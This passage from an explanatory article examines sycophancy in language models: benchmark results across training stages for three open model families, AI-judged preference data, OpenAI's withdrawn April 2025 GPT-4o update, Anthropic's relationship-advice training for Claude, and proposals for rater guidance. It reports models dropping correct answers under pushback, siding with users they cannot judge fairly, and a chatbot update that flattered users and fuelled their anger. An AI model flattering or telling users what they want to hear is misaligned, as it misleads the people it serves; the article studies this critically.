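The researchers used three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a maths or medical question when the user disputes it. In a test by Perez and colleagues, users describe themselves and their opinions, then ask what the model thinks. The score is the share of answers that agree with the user, so 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT, by Cheng and colleagues, covers personal advice.

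| Benchmark and model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval, OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
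| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

The fine-tuned model's score was at least 92% of the preference-trained model's in every row. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it in four others. On personal advice, fine-tuning added 27 to 35 points. Preference training added 4.0 points for OLMo 3 but subtracted 2.4 for SmolLM3 and 0.8 for Tülu 3.

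The 92% figure sometimes understates the effect of preference training. Tülu 3 sided with users' opinions 72.1% of the time before fine-tuning, 84.8% after it and 92.0% after preference training. The fine-tuned score was already 92% of the score after preference training, but preference training still supplied 7.2 of the 19.9 percentage points gained, or 36%. This problem doesn't arise on the advice benchmark, where nearly all of the increase came with fine-tuning.

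OLMo 3's largest increase on opinions, 11.7 points, came in a final stage of reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues describe this stage as training on verifiable rewards, such as whether a maths answer is right. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, an AI judge also scored open-ended conversations from 0 to 1 for quality. About 11% of the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots, and these appear to be the open-ended ones. The developers also left out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Some of the increase may therefore reflect the AI judge's preferences, though OLMo 3's score on personal advice fell slightly in this stage.

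### What changed in the advice

The ELEPHANT score in the table averages four measures. Two are rates of emotional validation, one in replies to general advice questions and one in replies to people whom the AmITheAsshole forum had blamed. The other two are indirect language in general advice and acceptance of the assumptions in users' statements. Half of the score therefore measures emotional validation, which replies A and B both offer the woman who read her boyfriend's messages.

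Yang and colleagues also report more specific results in an appendix. The posts from people the forum had blamed are closest to the woman's question. Each cell in this table gives the fine-tuned model's figure first, then the preference-trained model's.

| Response to blamed posters | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validates their emotions | 61.4% / 51.7% | 74.0% / 87.6% | 55.6% / 51.1% |
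| Uses indirect language | 73.0% / 69.2% | 65.8% / 83.9% | 67.2% / 82.8% |
| Accepts their framing | 89.0% / 90.0% | 87.7% / 70.5% | 92.5% / 91.0% |
| Clears them in a one-word verdict | 81.7% / 54.2% | 88.4% / 90.6% | 95.2% / 99.1% |

Preference training made OLMo 3 more sympathetic and more indirect, but 17 points less likely to accept the poster's framing. That looks like a move towards reply B, which comforts the woman and then questions her view of the quarrel. But when OLMo 3 had to give a one-word verdict, it cleared slightly more of the blamed posters than it had before preference training.

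SmolLM3 changed differently. Its framing score barely moved, but it cleared far fewer blamed posters. Part of the drop came from a rise in the share of answers with no usable verdict, from 10.9% to 17.4%, because these counted as not sycophantic. Among posts that did get a verdict, the share it cleared still fell from about 92% to 66%.

Tülu 3's verdicts are weaker evidence of whether it takes sides, because it cleared almost everyone and may do so regardless of what a post says. Even before preference training, when the researchers gave it both sides of the same conflict, it cleared both tellers in 97.5% of pairs.

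Preference training thus had large effects on some kinds of advice, but these effects often went in opposite directions and partly cancelled out in the average. The average also depends on which measures it includes. Tülu 3's score falls by 0.8 points with the four measures that Yang and colleagues chose, but rises by 1.5 points with all seven open-ended measures in the appendix. Preference training would then have raised the score in five of nine comparisons, though the average effect would still be small.

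The framing scores need some caution because GPT-4o assigned them. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) had people and AI judges apply ELEPHANT's criteria to replies about romantic relationships. One judge, Gemini 3 Flash, matched people fairly well on validation but poorly on framing. For some wordings of the question, its rate of accepted framing was 50 percentage points higher than people's. If GPT-4o makes similar errors, the framing scores in the table could be far off. The 17-point drop between checkpoints is more believable, since a consistent error would affect both.

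### AI judges labelled the preferences

None of the three preference sets records people choosing between replies. For Tülu 3's set, the developers collected four replies to each prompt from a pool of models. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), GPT-4o then scored each reply from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The reply with the highest average became the preferred reply, and the developers picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) estimates that GPT-4o's labels cost about $10,000.

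OLMo 3's developers combined AI-judged pairs with pairs that needed no judge, in which they treated a large model's reply as better than a much smaller model's. They took this approach from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a model built with public datasets, and Yang and colleagues list its preference data as Tülu 3's set plus pairs of replies from a large and a small model. Two of the three families therefore share many labels, so their results are less independent than they look.

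The study therefore shows that preference training with AI-made labels doesn't have to make a model much more agreeable. It can't show what would have happened if Anthropic's crowd workers or Chatbot Arena's voters had labelled the same replies. Half of every GPT-4o score was for honesty and truthfulness, which probably both favour B. A person who has just described their own quarrel and rates the replies without guidance may use very different criteria.

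Yang and colleagues did examine one set of human preferences, using a measurement inside the models. They took 450 questions from the opinion test and recorded the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, when it gave an answer that agreed with the user and when it gave one that didn't. The average difference between the two is a direction in the model's internal activity. Any text can then be scored with

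score = (average activity for this text − average activity for all training text) · direction

The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so a text scores high if it produces activity similar to that of an agreeing answer. In all three preference sets, preferred replies scored 0.020 to 0.025 higher on average than rejected ones. The labels therefore slightly favoured agreement, though the models' behaviour didn't consistently reflect this.

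For the human comparison, the researchers sampled 1,000 pairs of human-written replies to Reddit posts. In each pair, one reply had at least twice the other's score from users. The more popular reply scored higher on the sycophancy direction in 52.0 to 52.6% of pairs, depending on the model. The average gap on that direction was 0.006 to 0.010, between a quarter and a half of the gap in the same model family's own preference set.

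This suggests that Reddit users lean slightly towards agreement, perhaps less than AI judges do. But most of the voters were observers, and two human replies may differ less in sycophancy than two replies from different models, which would also shrink the gap. Yang and colleagues point out that Reddit replies scored lower overall than the models' training data, but acknowledge that this partly reflects human writing style. That makes the gap within pairs better evidence.

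The direction may not measure sycophancy well. Adding it to the activity of SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 made their open-ended answers more sycophantic by over 20 points on a 100-point scale, but it changed OLMo 3's answers by only 0.8 points. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset also consists of maths word problems, which seem unlikely to teach a model to flatter people.

That also weakens the researchers' argument that fine-tuning data gives a model more exposure to sycophancy. They found similar average scores in fine-tuning and preference data, but 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The number of examples isn't a good measure of influence either, because preference training teaches a model from the difference between two replies and so may change a trait more per example than imitation does.

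### Raters' influence on the example replies

If models learn to validate users during fine-tuning, it matters who wrote the replies they imitate. Tülu 3's developers kept existing replies if a person or a leading model such as GPT-4o had written them, and mostly used GPT-4o to write new ones. Of the 116,872 fine-tuning prompts for general conversation, 100,000 came from WildChat, with replies from GPT-4, and 16,632 (14%) came from two collections by volunteers and expert workers.

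The developers selected replies mainly by their source and their effect on benchmark results. They preferred replies from the best models, removed empty ones and those that mentioned a model or its maker, and adjusted the mixture to improve scores on skills such as maths, coding and chat. So for most conversational replies, the closest thing to an instruction about good advice was what OpenAI had already taught GPT-4.

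OpenAI's raters helped train GPT-4, so any preference they had for sympathetic replies could have passed to GPT-4, then to the WildChat conversations, and then to Tülu 3. If so, Yang and colleagues would attribute its effect on Tülu 3 to fine-tuning. They acknowledge this possibility but can't test it, because leading companies don't publish their training data.

Validation best fits this explanation. Using the same criteria, GPT-4o classed 19% of human-written replies to general advice questions as validating, and 7% of human-written replies to blamed posters. For Tülu 3 after fine-tuning, the figures were 65% and 56%. People giving advice online evidently don't validate very often, so the model probably learned much of this from other chatbots. Those chatbots may have learned it from raters, or from contractors who wrote sympathetic example replies.

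Before any fine-tuning, the three models already accepted the user's framing in 80 to 86% of their replies to general advice questions, compared with 63% for the human-written replies. Many of the models' replies were incoherent, but among the coherent ones the rate was higher, at 91 to 94%. A model that has only learned to continue text will usually answer the question as asked. If the woman asks whether her boyfriend's anger is unfair, such a model is likely to discuss his anger, even if no rater has rewarded it for ignoring the text messages.

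Training a model to sound kind may also make it agree more. Choi and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, which found that models trained to be warm and empathetic were more sycophantic. Raters who reward only a comforting tone could therefore get more endorsement than they wanted. But warmth and agreement don't always increase together, since OLMo 3 became more validating during preference training while accepting users' framing less often.

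To test raters' influence directly, researchers would train several copies of one fine-tuned checkpoint on the same pairs of advice replies. Each copy would learn from the choices of a different rater pool, or of raters given different instructions. The researchers would then compare the copies' advice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with opposite rubrics used this design, but an AI judge made the choices instead of people.

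### Users' ratings and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case in which human feedback may have changed a major chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

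OpenAI trains its chatbots with several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like a reply. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

A simple formula shows how that could happen:

combined gap = (1 − w) × main gap + w × thumbs gap

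Each gap is the reward of reply A minus the reward of reply B, and w is the weight of the thumbs signal. Suppose the main signal favours B by 0.2 and users' thumbs favour A by 0.6. As before, the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either reply, and β is 0.1. All the numbers are invented.

| Weight of the thumbs signal | Combined gap | Chatbot gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 12% |
| 0.2 | −0.04 | 40% |
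| 0.3 | 0.04 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 77% |

A modest change in the weights is enough to reverse the chatbot's usual answer, even though the main signal still favours B in every row and nobody has changed their mind about either reply.

OpenAI's account doesn't prove that the thumbs signal caused the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI says only that each change "may have played a part". It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and so "likely" amplified the shift, but it didn't publish a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal. The case is still better evidence about human feedback than the three open families are, because people supplied the feedback and the problem appeared soon after OpenAI started using it this way.

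The tests before release also relied on users' approval. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side replies and how much they used it. The results were favourable. But if users reward agreement, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a test that counts those ratings. Usage figures may have the same weakness, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to a chatbot that endorsed them.

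Some of OpenAI's expert testers, experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well, said that the model felt slightly off. However, they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks didn't test for sycophancy, and it decided to trust the users' results over the testers' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision, and said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when users like the model.

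### How users differ from paid raters

A user who rates a reply with a thumbs up or down is always the person who asked for advice, and their problem is real. If the woman receives reply A while her boyfriend is still furious, she rates it before she has talked to him and found out whether it helped. She also has no second reply to compare it with, whereas a paid rater who sees A next to B may realise that A leaves out the breach of trust.

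Users receive no guide, and nobody screens them or reviews their ratings. They also choose whether to rate a reply. People who feel strongly about it may be more likely to do so, while someone who quietly accepts criticism may just close the window. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but the rating alone doesn't show whether the chatbot made something up, misunderstood the question or said something true that hurt.

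Users do have an important advantage over paid raters because they know their own situation. The woman knows whether the couple had agreed to share their phones and whether her boyfriend has lied to her before. If she gives B a thumbs-down because it missed something like this, her rating contains information that no paid rater has. But a developer can't easily tell such a rating from one by somebody who didn't want to hear that she was wrong. Paid raters might be able to tell the difference if they saw the whole conversation and the user's explanation.

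### Training Claude on relationship conflicts

Anthropic has tried to reduce sycophancy in relationship advice without relying on ratings from either group. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes this work, which followed from the finding that Claude was sycophantic in 25% of relationship conversations, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall. The rate was 38% in conversations about spirituality.

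These rates are much lower than the ELEPHANT scores because they measure something different. Anthropic's automatic classifier assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. A sympathetic sentence alone wouldn't count against Claude. Typical failures included agreeing that a user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, and helping users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

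Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, and 25% of those were sycophantic, which accounts for about a third of all the sycophantic guidance conversations. Anthropic therefore chose to work on relationships, even though the rate of sycophancy was higher for spirituality.

Anthropic points to pushback from users as one cause of the higher sycophancy rate in relationship conversations, since pushback is more common there and doubles Claude's rate of sycophancy, from 9% to 18%. But pushback was only 6 percentage points more common in relationship conversations than in other areas. If it has the same effect everywhere, that difference would add only about half a point to the sycophancy rate for relationships, which was 16 points above the overall rate. Pushback may have a stronger effect in relationship conversations, or most of the gap may come from something else, such as the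 one-sided accounts that Anthropic also mentions.

Anthropic's researchers used the patterns they found to write artificial relationship scenarios, such as ones where a user criticises Claude's first assessment or adds a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario. A separate copy of Claude, rather than human raters, then graded the replies. It judged how well they followed Anthropic's constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should behave, which took the place of annotation instructions.

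The researchers tested the resulting models on real conversations that users had shared through Claude's feedback button and in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. They gave the new model part of each conversation as if it had written the earlier replies, which makes changing course harder. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often on relationship questions as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and sycophancy also fell in other areas. Anthropic used these conversations to find failures, whereas OpenAI had used its thumbs data as a reward.

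In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 wrote that the messages themselves weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

Anthropic cautions that many things changed between the two models, so it can't say how much the new training data contributed. The test may also favour newer models, because it uses conversations in which older ones had already failed. Since Claude graded both the training replies and the test results, a form of endorsement that Claude doesn't detect could have remained after training without appearing in the figures.

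## Proposals for better rater guidance

When Claude grades replies against Anthropic's constitution, Anthropic intends the grades to reflect its own idea of good advice. Human raters often don't know whose idea to apply. When comparing two replies, they could choose the one the company would want, the one that would most help the person asking, or the one that chatbots in general ought to give. Guide writers have to settle this first, because it determines whether a rater who chooses a reply just because they like being agreed with is making a mistake.

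### Whose judgement a rater expresses

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. In the extension model, they stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every reply. In the evidence model, they tell the designers something the designers don't know, either about facts or about what a community believes or prefers. In the authority model, raters decide how the chatbot should behave, and their decision counts because of who they are. Coyne compares such raters to a "mini-legislature". They need to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer probably has to agree to be bound by their decisions.

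The table applies these roles to a rater who picks A because agreement is pleasant. The questions are illustrations.

| Role | A question that fits it | What the taste for agreement is | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which reply would the company want? | An error, unless the designers share it | Correct or replace the rater |
| Evidence about facts | Which reply is likelier to help the couple settle this? | A bias | Recruit people who know about couples |
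| Evidence about preferences | Which reply would most users like better? | Part of the answer | Keep it, and sample users fairly |
| Authority | Should a chatbot take the user's side here? | One consideration the rater may weigh | Accept the group's decision |

Removing this rater is sensible quality control under the extension model but closer to rigging a vote under the authority model, so Coyne considers the two models incompatible. The question's wording also matters under the authority model, because a rater who would enjoy receiving A may still think chatbots shouldn't give it.

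Coyne reads OpenAI's InstructGPT project as a case of extension, in which raters are meant to reproduce the designers' judgement, and Anthropic's 2022 project as a case of evidence. But OpenAI told its contractors to judge whether replies were helpful, truthful and harmless without making clear whose standard to apply. Coyne calls the likely result "fragmentation", a dataset that mixes guesses about company policy with the raters' own opinions. OpenAI also told raters to break ties by choosing the reply they would rather receive, which left room for personal taste.

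Coyne leaves open whether this kind of confusion helps explain sycophancy. The withdrawn GPT-4o update looks like a plausible case, because OpenAI used a thumbs-up, which is evidence that a user liked a reply, as one signal of how good the reply was.

Coyne thinks the right role for raters depends on what would make an answer correct. Whether secretly reading a partner's phone tends to damage trust is a factual question. Whether people in a given community regard a partner's phone as private depends on the views of that community. Coyne would largely leave tone to the company, which has an interest in how its product talks. Reasonable people may keep disagreeing about whether weeks of worry excused the woman, and Coyne thinks only extension or authority fits that question. Raters who make a single choice between A and B answer all these questions at once, so Coyne recommends splitting the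 task into separate dimensions, each with suitable raters and instructions. The developer must then decide how much each dimension should count.

### Scoring behaviours before choosing

Chi and colleagues' scheme is one example of such a division. It splits soothing, reframing and endorsement into three behaviours each. The three kinds of endorsement are agreeing with the user about blame, stating the user's guess about someone's motives or the future as fact, and heightening the emotion. Raters first decide whether a reply contains each behaviour. If it does, they score its strength from 1 to 4, and otherwise it counts as 0. This separates raters who missed a behaviour from those who noticed it but misjudged its strength.

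On the blame scale, "That was unfair and disrespectful" is an example of a 2. Adding that the other person was completely wrong raises the score to 3, and condemning their character raises it to 4. The wording of several scales could confuse lay raters because it describes level 1 as the absence of a behaviour that they should already have marked as present.

Reply A agrees with the woman about blame in plain terms, so it would probably score 2 for blame. It would score 0 on the other two measures because it doesn't guess at the boyfriend's motives or use inflammatory language. Chi and colleagues average the three scores, so A's endorsement would be (2 + 0 + 0)/3, or 0.67 out of 4. That looks harmless even though the reply takes her side completely. A developer who wants to catch quiet endorsement should look at the blame score or the highest of the three.

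Raters who have scored the behaviours may still prefer the endorsing reply. Chi and colleagues' lay participants scored all nine, yet found the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful. The developer could instead combine the scores:

final score = helpfulness − λ × endorsement

The number λ sets the penalty for endorsement. If reply A scores 2.9 for helpfulness and 2 for blame, while reply B scores 2.7 and 0, B ranks higher when λ exceeds 0.1. But the same penalty applies to a reply that rightly tells someone their partner is mistreating them. The scheme only describes what a reply does, so someone still has to judge whether agreeing with the user was justified.

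It is also slow, because giving two answers for each of nine behaviours in each reply can mean 36 answers per pair instead of one choice. A shorter form covering only blame and motives would need at most eight, which seems more realistic for raters with a time limit.

### Trained raters and AI judges

Since lay raters often miss endorsement, a developer could pay a few clinically trained people to score a sample, then have an AI judge that agrees with their scores rate the rest. The two AI judges in Chi and colleagues' study came fairly close to the trained raters' average on endorsement.

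This result warrants caution. The trained raters' agreement with each other on endorsement could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64, so the standard is uncertain. The researchers also used one judge's scores to pick replies with especially high or low endorsement, which are easier to agree on than a typical selection. The AI judges agreed more with each other (0.75) than with the trained raters, which could mean that the human scores are noisier or that the judges miss the same things.

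An AI judge can produce many ratings cheaply, so most of the cost is in the expert sample. A careful developer would need a new sample whenever the rubric, the judge or the kind of message changes.

The main objection is that clinicians have no special standing to rule on what partners owe each other, though their training may help them predict how a distressed person will take criticism. A developer who adopts their ratings wholesale also adopts their professional norms. Many counsellors avoid declaring who is right, for example, so they might mark down both A and B and prefer a reply that asks the woman what privacy means to her and her partner. That approach may suit a weekly appointment better than a single question to a chatbot.

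### Representative pools

Other proposals change who decides. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, for example, suggest representative rater pools. The small preference for agreement in the Community Alignment dataset is only weak evidence for this suggestion.

Coyne points out that representative and diverse rater pools serve different purposes. A representative pool matches the population's proportions, which matters if raters are voting or the developer wants to know what the public prefers. A diverse pool includes people with relevant experiences, even rare ones. If the aim is to find out how advice can do harm, a few people who have lived with a controlling partner may notice something that raters in a representative pool miss.

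Recruiting a cross-section of the public is wasted effort if the developer then drops everyone who disagrees with the majority. Coyne also warns companies against advertising public input while keeping control of the result, because this can appear to shift responsibility onto people who never had any power.

If most people like being agreed with, a representative pool will also reproduce that preference. One way around this is to let the public choose the rules instead of choosing between replies. In Collective Constitutional AI, which Coyne discusses, a group chosen to be representative writes principles and an AI judge applies them. Such a group could decide whether a chatbot should tell users when they seem to be in the wrong, without its members having to resist a flattering reply as they decide.

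### Weighting data by whether agreement is deserved

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest auditing a dataset by whether the user's claim deserves agreement, then reweighting the different kinds of examples before training. This is meant to stop a model from learning that agreement is good in general when it was only good because most users in the data were right.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, users are right in 90% of pairs and wrong in 10%. When users are right, raters prefer the more agreeable reply in 60% of pairs. The reward model is crude and scores replies only on which one agrees more with the user. The chatbot starts out equally likely to agree or disagree. The table shows what happens if the developer gives the pairs where users are right the same total weight as the pairs where they are wrong.

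| When the user is wrong, the agreeing reply wins | Its share overall, before / after reweighting | Chatbot agrees when β = 0.1, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 58% / 50% | 96% / 50% |
| 65% | 60.5% / 62.5% | 99% / 99% |

Reweighting works in the first row because raters prefer correction when the user is wrong. In the second row, raters prefer agreement even when the user is wrong, so giving those pairs more weight makes the problem slightly worse. Chatbot Arena's votes on invalid moral claims look more like the second row. A developer could fix such data only by overruling the voters or discarding their choices, which amounts to the extension model.

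The method takes little work once an AI judge has labelled the claims, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader matched a panel of five experts on 92.9% of 99 further examples. But the method depends on knowing who is right. The woman's claim that her boyfriend is being unfair is contested, so reweighting can help with her false beliefs about facts but not much with the quarrel itself.

### Retesting raters

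A company can also show raters some pairs twice and give less weight to people who keep changing their minds. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or downweighting answers with no preference behind them, interpreting preferences formed on the spot with caution, and rewriting questions that people misunderstand. They would give full weight in training only to stable preferences.

They accept that complete testing would be expensive and suggest repeating a small subset of items. This can show whether a project has a problem but is a weak basis for judging individual raters. If a rater makes the same choice 68% of the time and repeats 20 comparisons, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. With 100 repeats, it is still about 9 points.

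Strict filtering could also remove many raters. When two prompts in the harm dataset had the same meaning, the same rater's scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. Some raters who change their minds about a quarrel may see a case for both partners, while a rater who always sides with the storyteller would be perfectly consistent.

A company could adapt the test that Cheng and colleagues gave chatbots, showing raters a woman's account of a privacy dispute with her boyfriend in one session and his account in another. A rater who prefers the reply that clears the storyteller of blame both times is rewarding agreement, whatever they think about privacy.

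### Waiting for the consequences

Raters usually judge advice before anyone has acted on it. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang and colleagues argue that such ratings depend on the rater's prediction of the outcome, so a chatbot can earn approval by making the outcome look better than it will be. They propose hindsight feedback, in which a model simulates what might happen after the advice and the rater sees the simulation before judging. Models they trained this way for consumer tasks such as shopping advice served users' goals better than models trained on immediate ratings.

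A shopping simulation can show that a product lacks a feature the customer asked for. A simulated boyfriend's reaction is harder to trust because it comes from the model's assumptions. B will look good if the model predicts that apologies work, and A will look good if it predicts that angry men calm down by themselves.

Real outcomes avoid this problem but take time to observe. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would change its feedback to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. The effect would depend largely on what it asks users, because long-term satisfaction with the chatbot could still reward endorsement, as Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study suggests.

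Outcomes also depend on many things besides the advice. If 60% of couples made up after a reply like B and 50% after one like A, a developer would need to follow about 385 users for each kind of reply to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many users would never report back, and breaking up is sometimes the better outcome, such as when one partner is cruel.

### Considering the absent person

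Bhattacharjee and colleagues count unfair treatment of absent parties as a form of sycophancy, which is a reason to mention those parties explicitly in rater guidance. The simplest way is to ask raters to imagine the absent person, such as a user's boyfriend, reading the reply. This takes a few seconds, but the experiments cited in *ASIDE* suggest that imagining someone's perspective is a poor substitute for hearing it.

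Showing raters both partners' accounts would give them that missing information, if a company could collect such pairs with consent. But the chatbot would still see only one account. Raters might reject B after learning that the couple had agreed to share their phones, which the chatbot could not have known. Over many such cases, however, training could favour replies that ask about the agreement or make their verdict depend on it, and these would be better than both A and B.

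### Which proposals have reached training

Most of the evidence above concerns ratings. The next table shows how far each idea has been tested by training a model.

| Proposal | Tested in training? |
|---|---|
| Separate scores for defined behaviours | Partly. Tülu 3's developers used four general scores, but not one for endorsement. |
| AI judges with written criteria | Yes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested opposite rubrics, and Anthropic trained on relationship scenarios. Neither used a judge checked against clinicians. |
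| Representative pools | Partly. Kirk and colleagues trained on ratings from a diverse pool, but not on a narrow pool for comparison. |
| Reweighting by whether the user is right | No. Bhattacharjee and colleagues only propose it. |
| Filtering inconsistent raters | No. Ghafouri and colleagues leave its effect on reward models open. |
| Hindsight feedback | Yes, on consumer tasks. |

Only Anthropic's work targeted relationship advice, and it didn't isolate the effect of the new training data.

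### A sample guide

The following guide is an illustration that combines several of these ideas. Nobody has tested it.

1. Write down what the user wants: comfort, a judgement, a plan or some mixture.
2. Mark whether each reply treats the user's feelings as understandable. This does not count as taking sides.
3. Find every statement about who is at fault or what an absent person thinks. Check whether the user's message supports it, and be equally strict with statements for and against the user.
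4. Write down one fair objection the absent person could make to each reply.
5. Mark scorn or lecturing separately from criticism.
6. Choose the reply that would serve the user better in a month, even if you would rather receive the other one. If this depends on a missing fact, name the fact and mark the pair undecided.

Both replies pass the second step. A has a problem at the third because the woman's message doesn't show that her boyfriend caused the quarrel or that he is overreacting. B's criticism is better supported, since she says she read his messages while he slept, but B still assumes the couple had no agreement about phones. The boyfriend could object that A ignores what she did, and he might make the smaller complaint that B doesn't say how she should avoid doing it again. A rater following the guide should therefore choose B, while one who picks the more pleasant reply would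 choose A.

Small changes to her message produce different results.

| What the woman adds | More pleasant reply | Choice under the sample guide |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A | B |
| They had agreed that either could read the other's phone | A | A, narrowly. B's main criticism no longer holds, though A still overstates his fault. |
| She knows she was wrong and only wants to calm down | A | Undecided. B repeats what she has admitted, and A blames him without support. |
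| He threw a plate at the wall during the argument | A | Neither. Both replies miss a possible danger. |

Raters told to penalise endorsement would wrongly choose B in the second row too. The third and fourth rows show why raters need a way to reject both replies or explain what is missing. The chatbot learns nothing from these pairs if the developer discards them, but a writer could use the raters' notes to produce a better reply for supervised fine-tuning.

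The third step is probably the easiest to apply, because raters can check it against the text. The last step requires them to predict what a stranger's life will be like in a month, and the game experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that raters might follow it least.

### The case against more guidance

More guidance can make advice worse. Raters told to look for endorsement may start to treat any kindness as suspicious, and a chatbot trained on their choices could become cold. They could also reward criticism for its own sake, though the critical chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live chats had no better grounds for its verdicts than the endorsing one. Companies wrote their rules against preaching because preachy replies annoy people, sometimes with good reason.

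Users may also reasonably want support more than an assessment. Chi and colleagues compared GPT-5.6's replies to posts from venting forums and advice forums, leaving out posts that used words such as "vent" or "advice". Replies to venting posts were 0.58 standard deviations more soothing and 0.31 standard deviations more endorsing. The difference in endorsement shrank to 0.23 after the researchers controlled for post length, topic, negative emotion and conflict. The model was evidently responding to something in how people wrote.

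A considerate friend would make some of this adjustment too. Someone who has had an awful day at work doesn't need to hear the manager's side. A guide designed for questions like the woman's would work badly in this case unless raters first considered what the user wanted. Even a user who wants support may be poorly served by an answer that invents motives for another person's behaviour.

These objections are strong against rules that penalise warmth or agreement in general, but much weaker against asking raters whether a user's message supports what a reply claims about somebody else. Asking this protects users from unfair criticism as well as flattery, and it doesn't limit how comforting a reply can be.

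Better ratings also can't control everything that happens after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that putting a matching user profile just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Chatbots that remember their users may therefore need safeguards beyond rater guidance.

### OpenAI's public rules

OpenAI's Model Spec addresses many of the same conflicts. *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026) quotes the February 2025 version as saying that the assistant shouldn't agree to everything like a sycophant and may "politely push back" when a request conflicts with established principles or the user's best interests. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* quotes the same version's comparison of the assistant to a "firm sounding board". Both passages favour B, though they apply more directly to requests and ideas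 than to accounts of a quarrel.

OpenAI published the latest version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says it has organised its guidance around five values. One of these is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The advice affects the boyfriend, so this value gives raters a stronger reason to consider him than the instruction to help the user does.

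The new version also warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The model should consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. For example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. But the model should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's own decision. B fits this well because it raises the breach of trust and suggests an apology, then leaves the choice to her.

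This resembles hindsight feedback and the last step of the sample guide, but it better protects the user's freedom to disagree. Mowshowitz notes that users can still explicitly override the principles at the user level. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI said it preferred to make as many instructions as possible weak defaults, which context alone can override, partly to avoid paternalism. A rater applying the same approach would give comfort more weight if the woman had asked only for comfort.

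Two features of the new version could cause trouble for raters. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the update, explains that OpenAI deleted most of its detailed style rules and wants style to follow users' preferences more closely. This is sensible for tone, but a rater could mistake a user's wish for agreement for a style preference. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have answers that are too obvious and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Raters would have the same problem with a guide whose examples all involved blatant flattery, since A contains none.

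OpenAI has measured how often its models comply with the Spec, and reported on its alignment blog that the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s overall, higher than earlier models. It expected part of the increase because the Spec had changed since it trained the older models. The overall score covers much besides sycophancy, including honesty and the handling of high-risk situations. In the October 2026 version of the Spec, OpenAI still warns that its production models do not fully reflect it.
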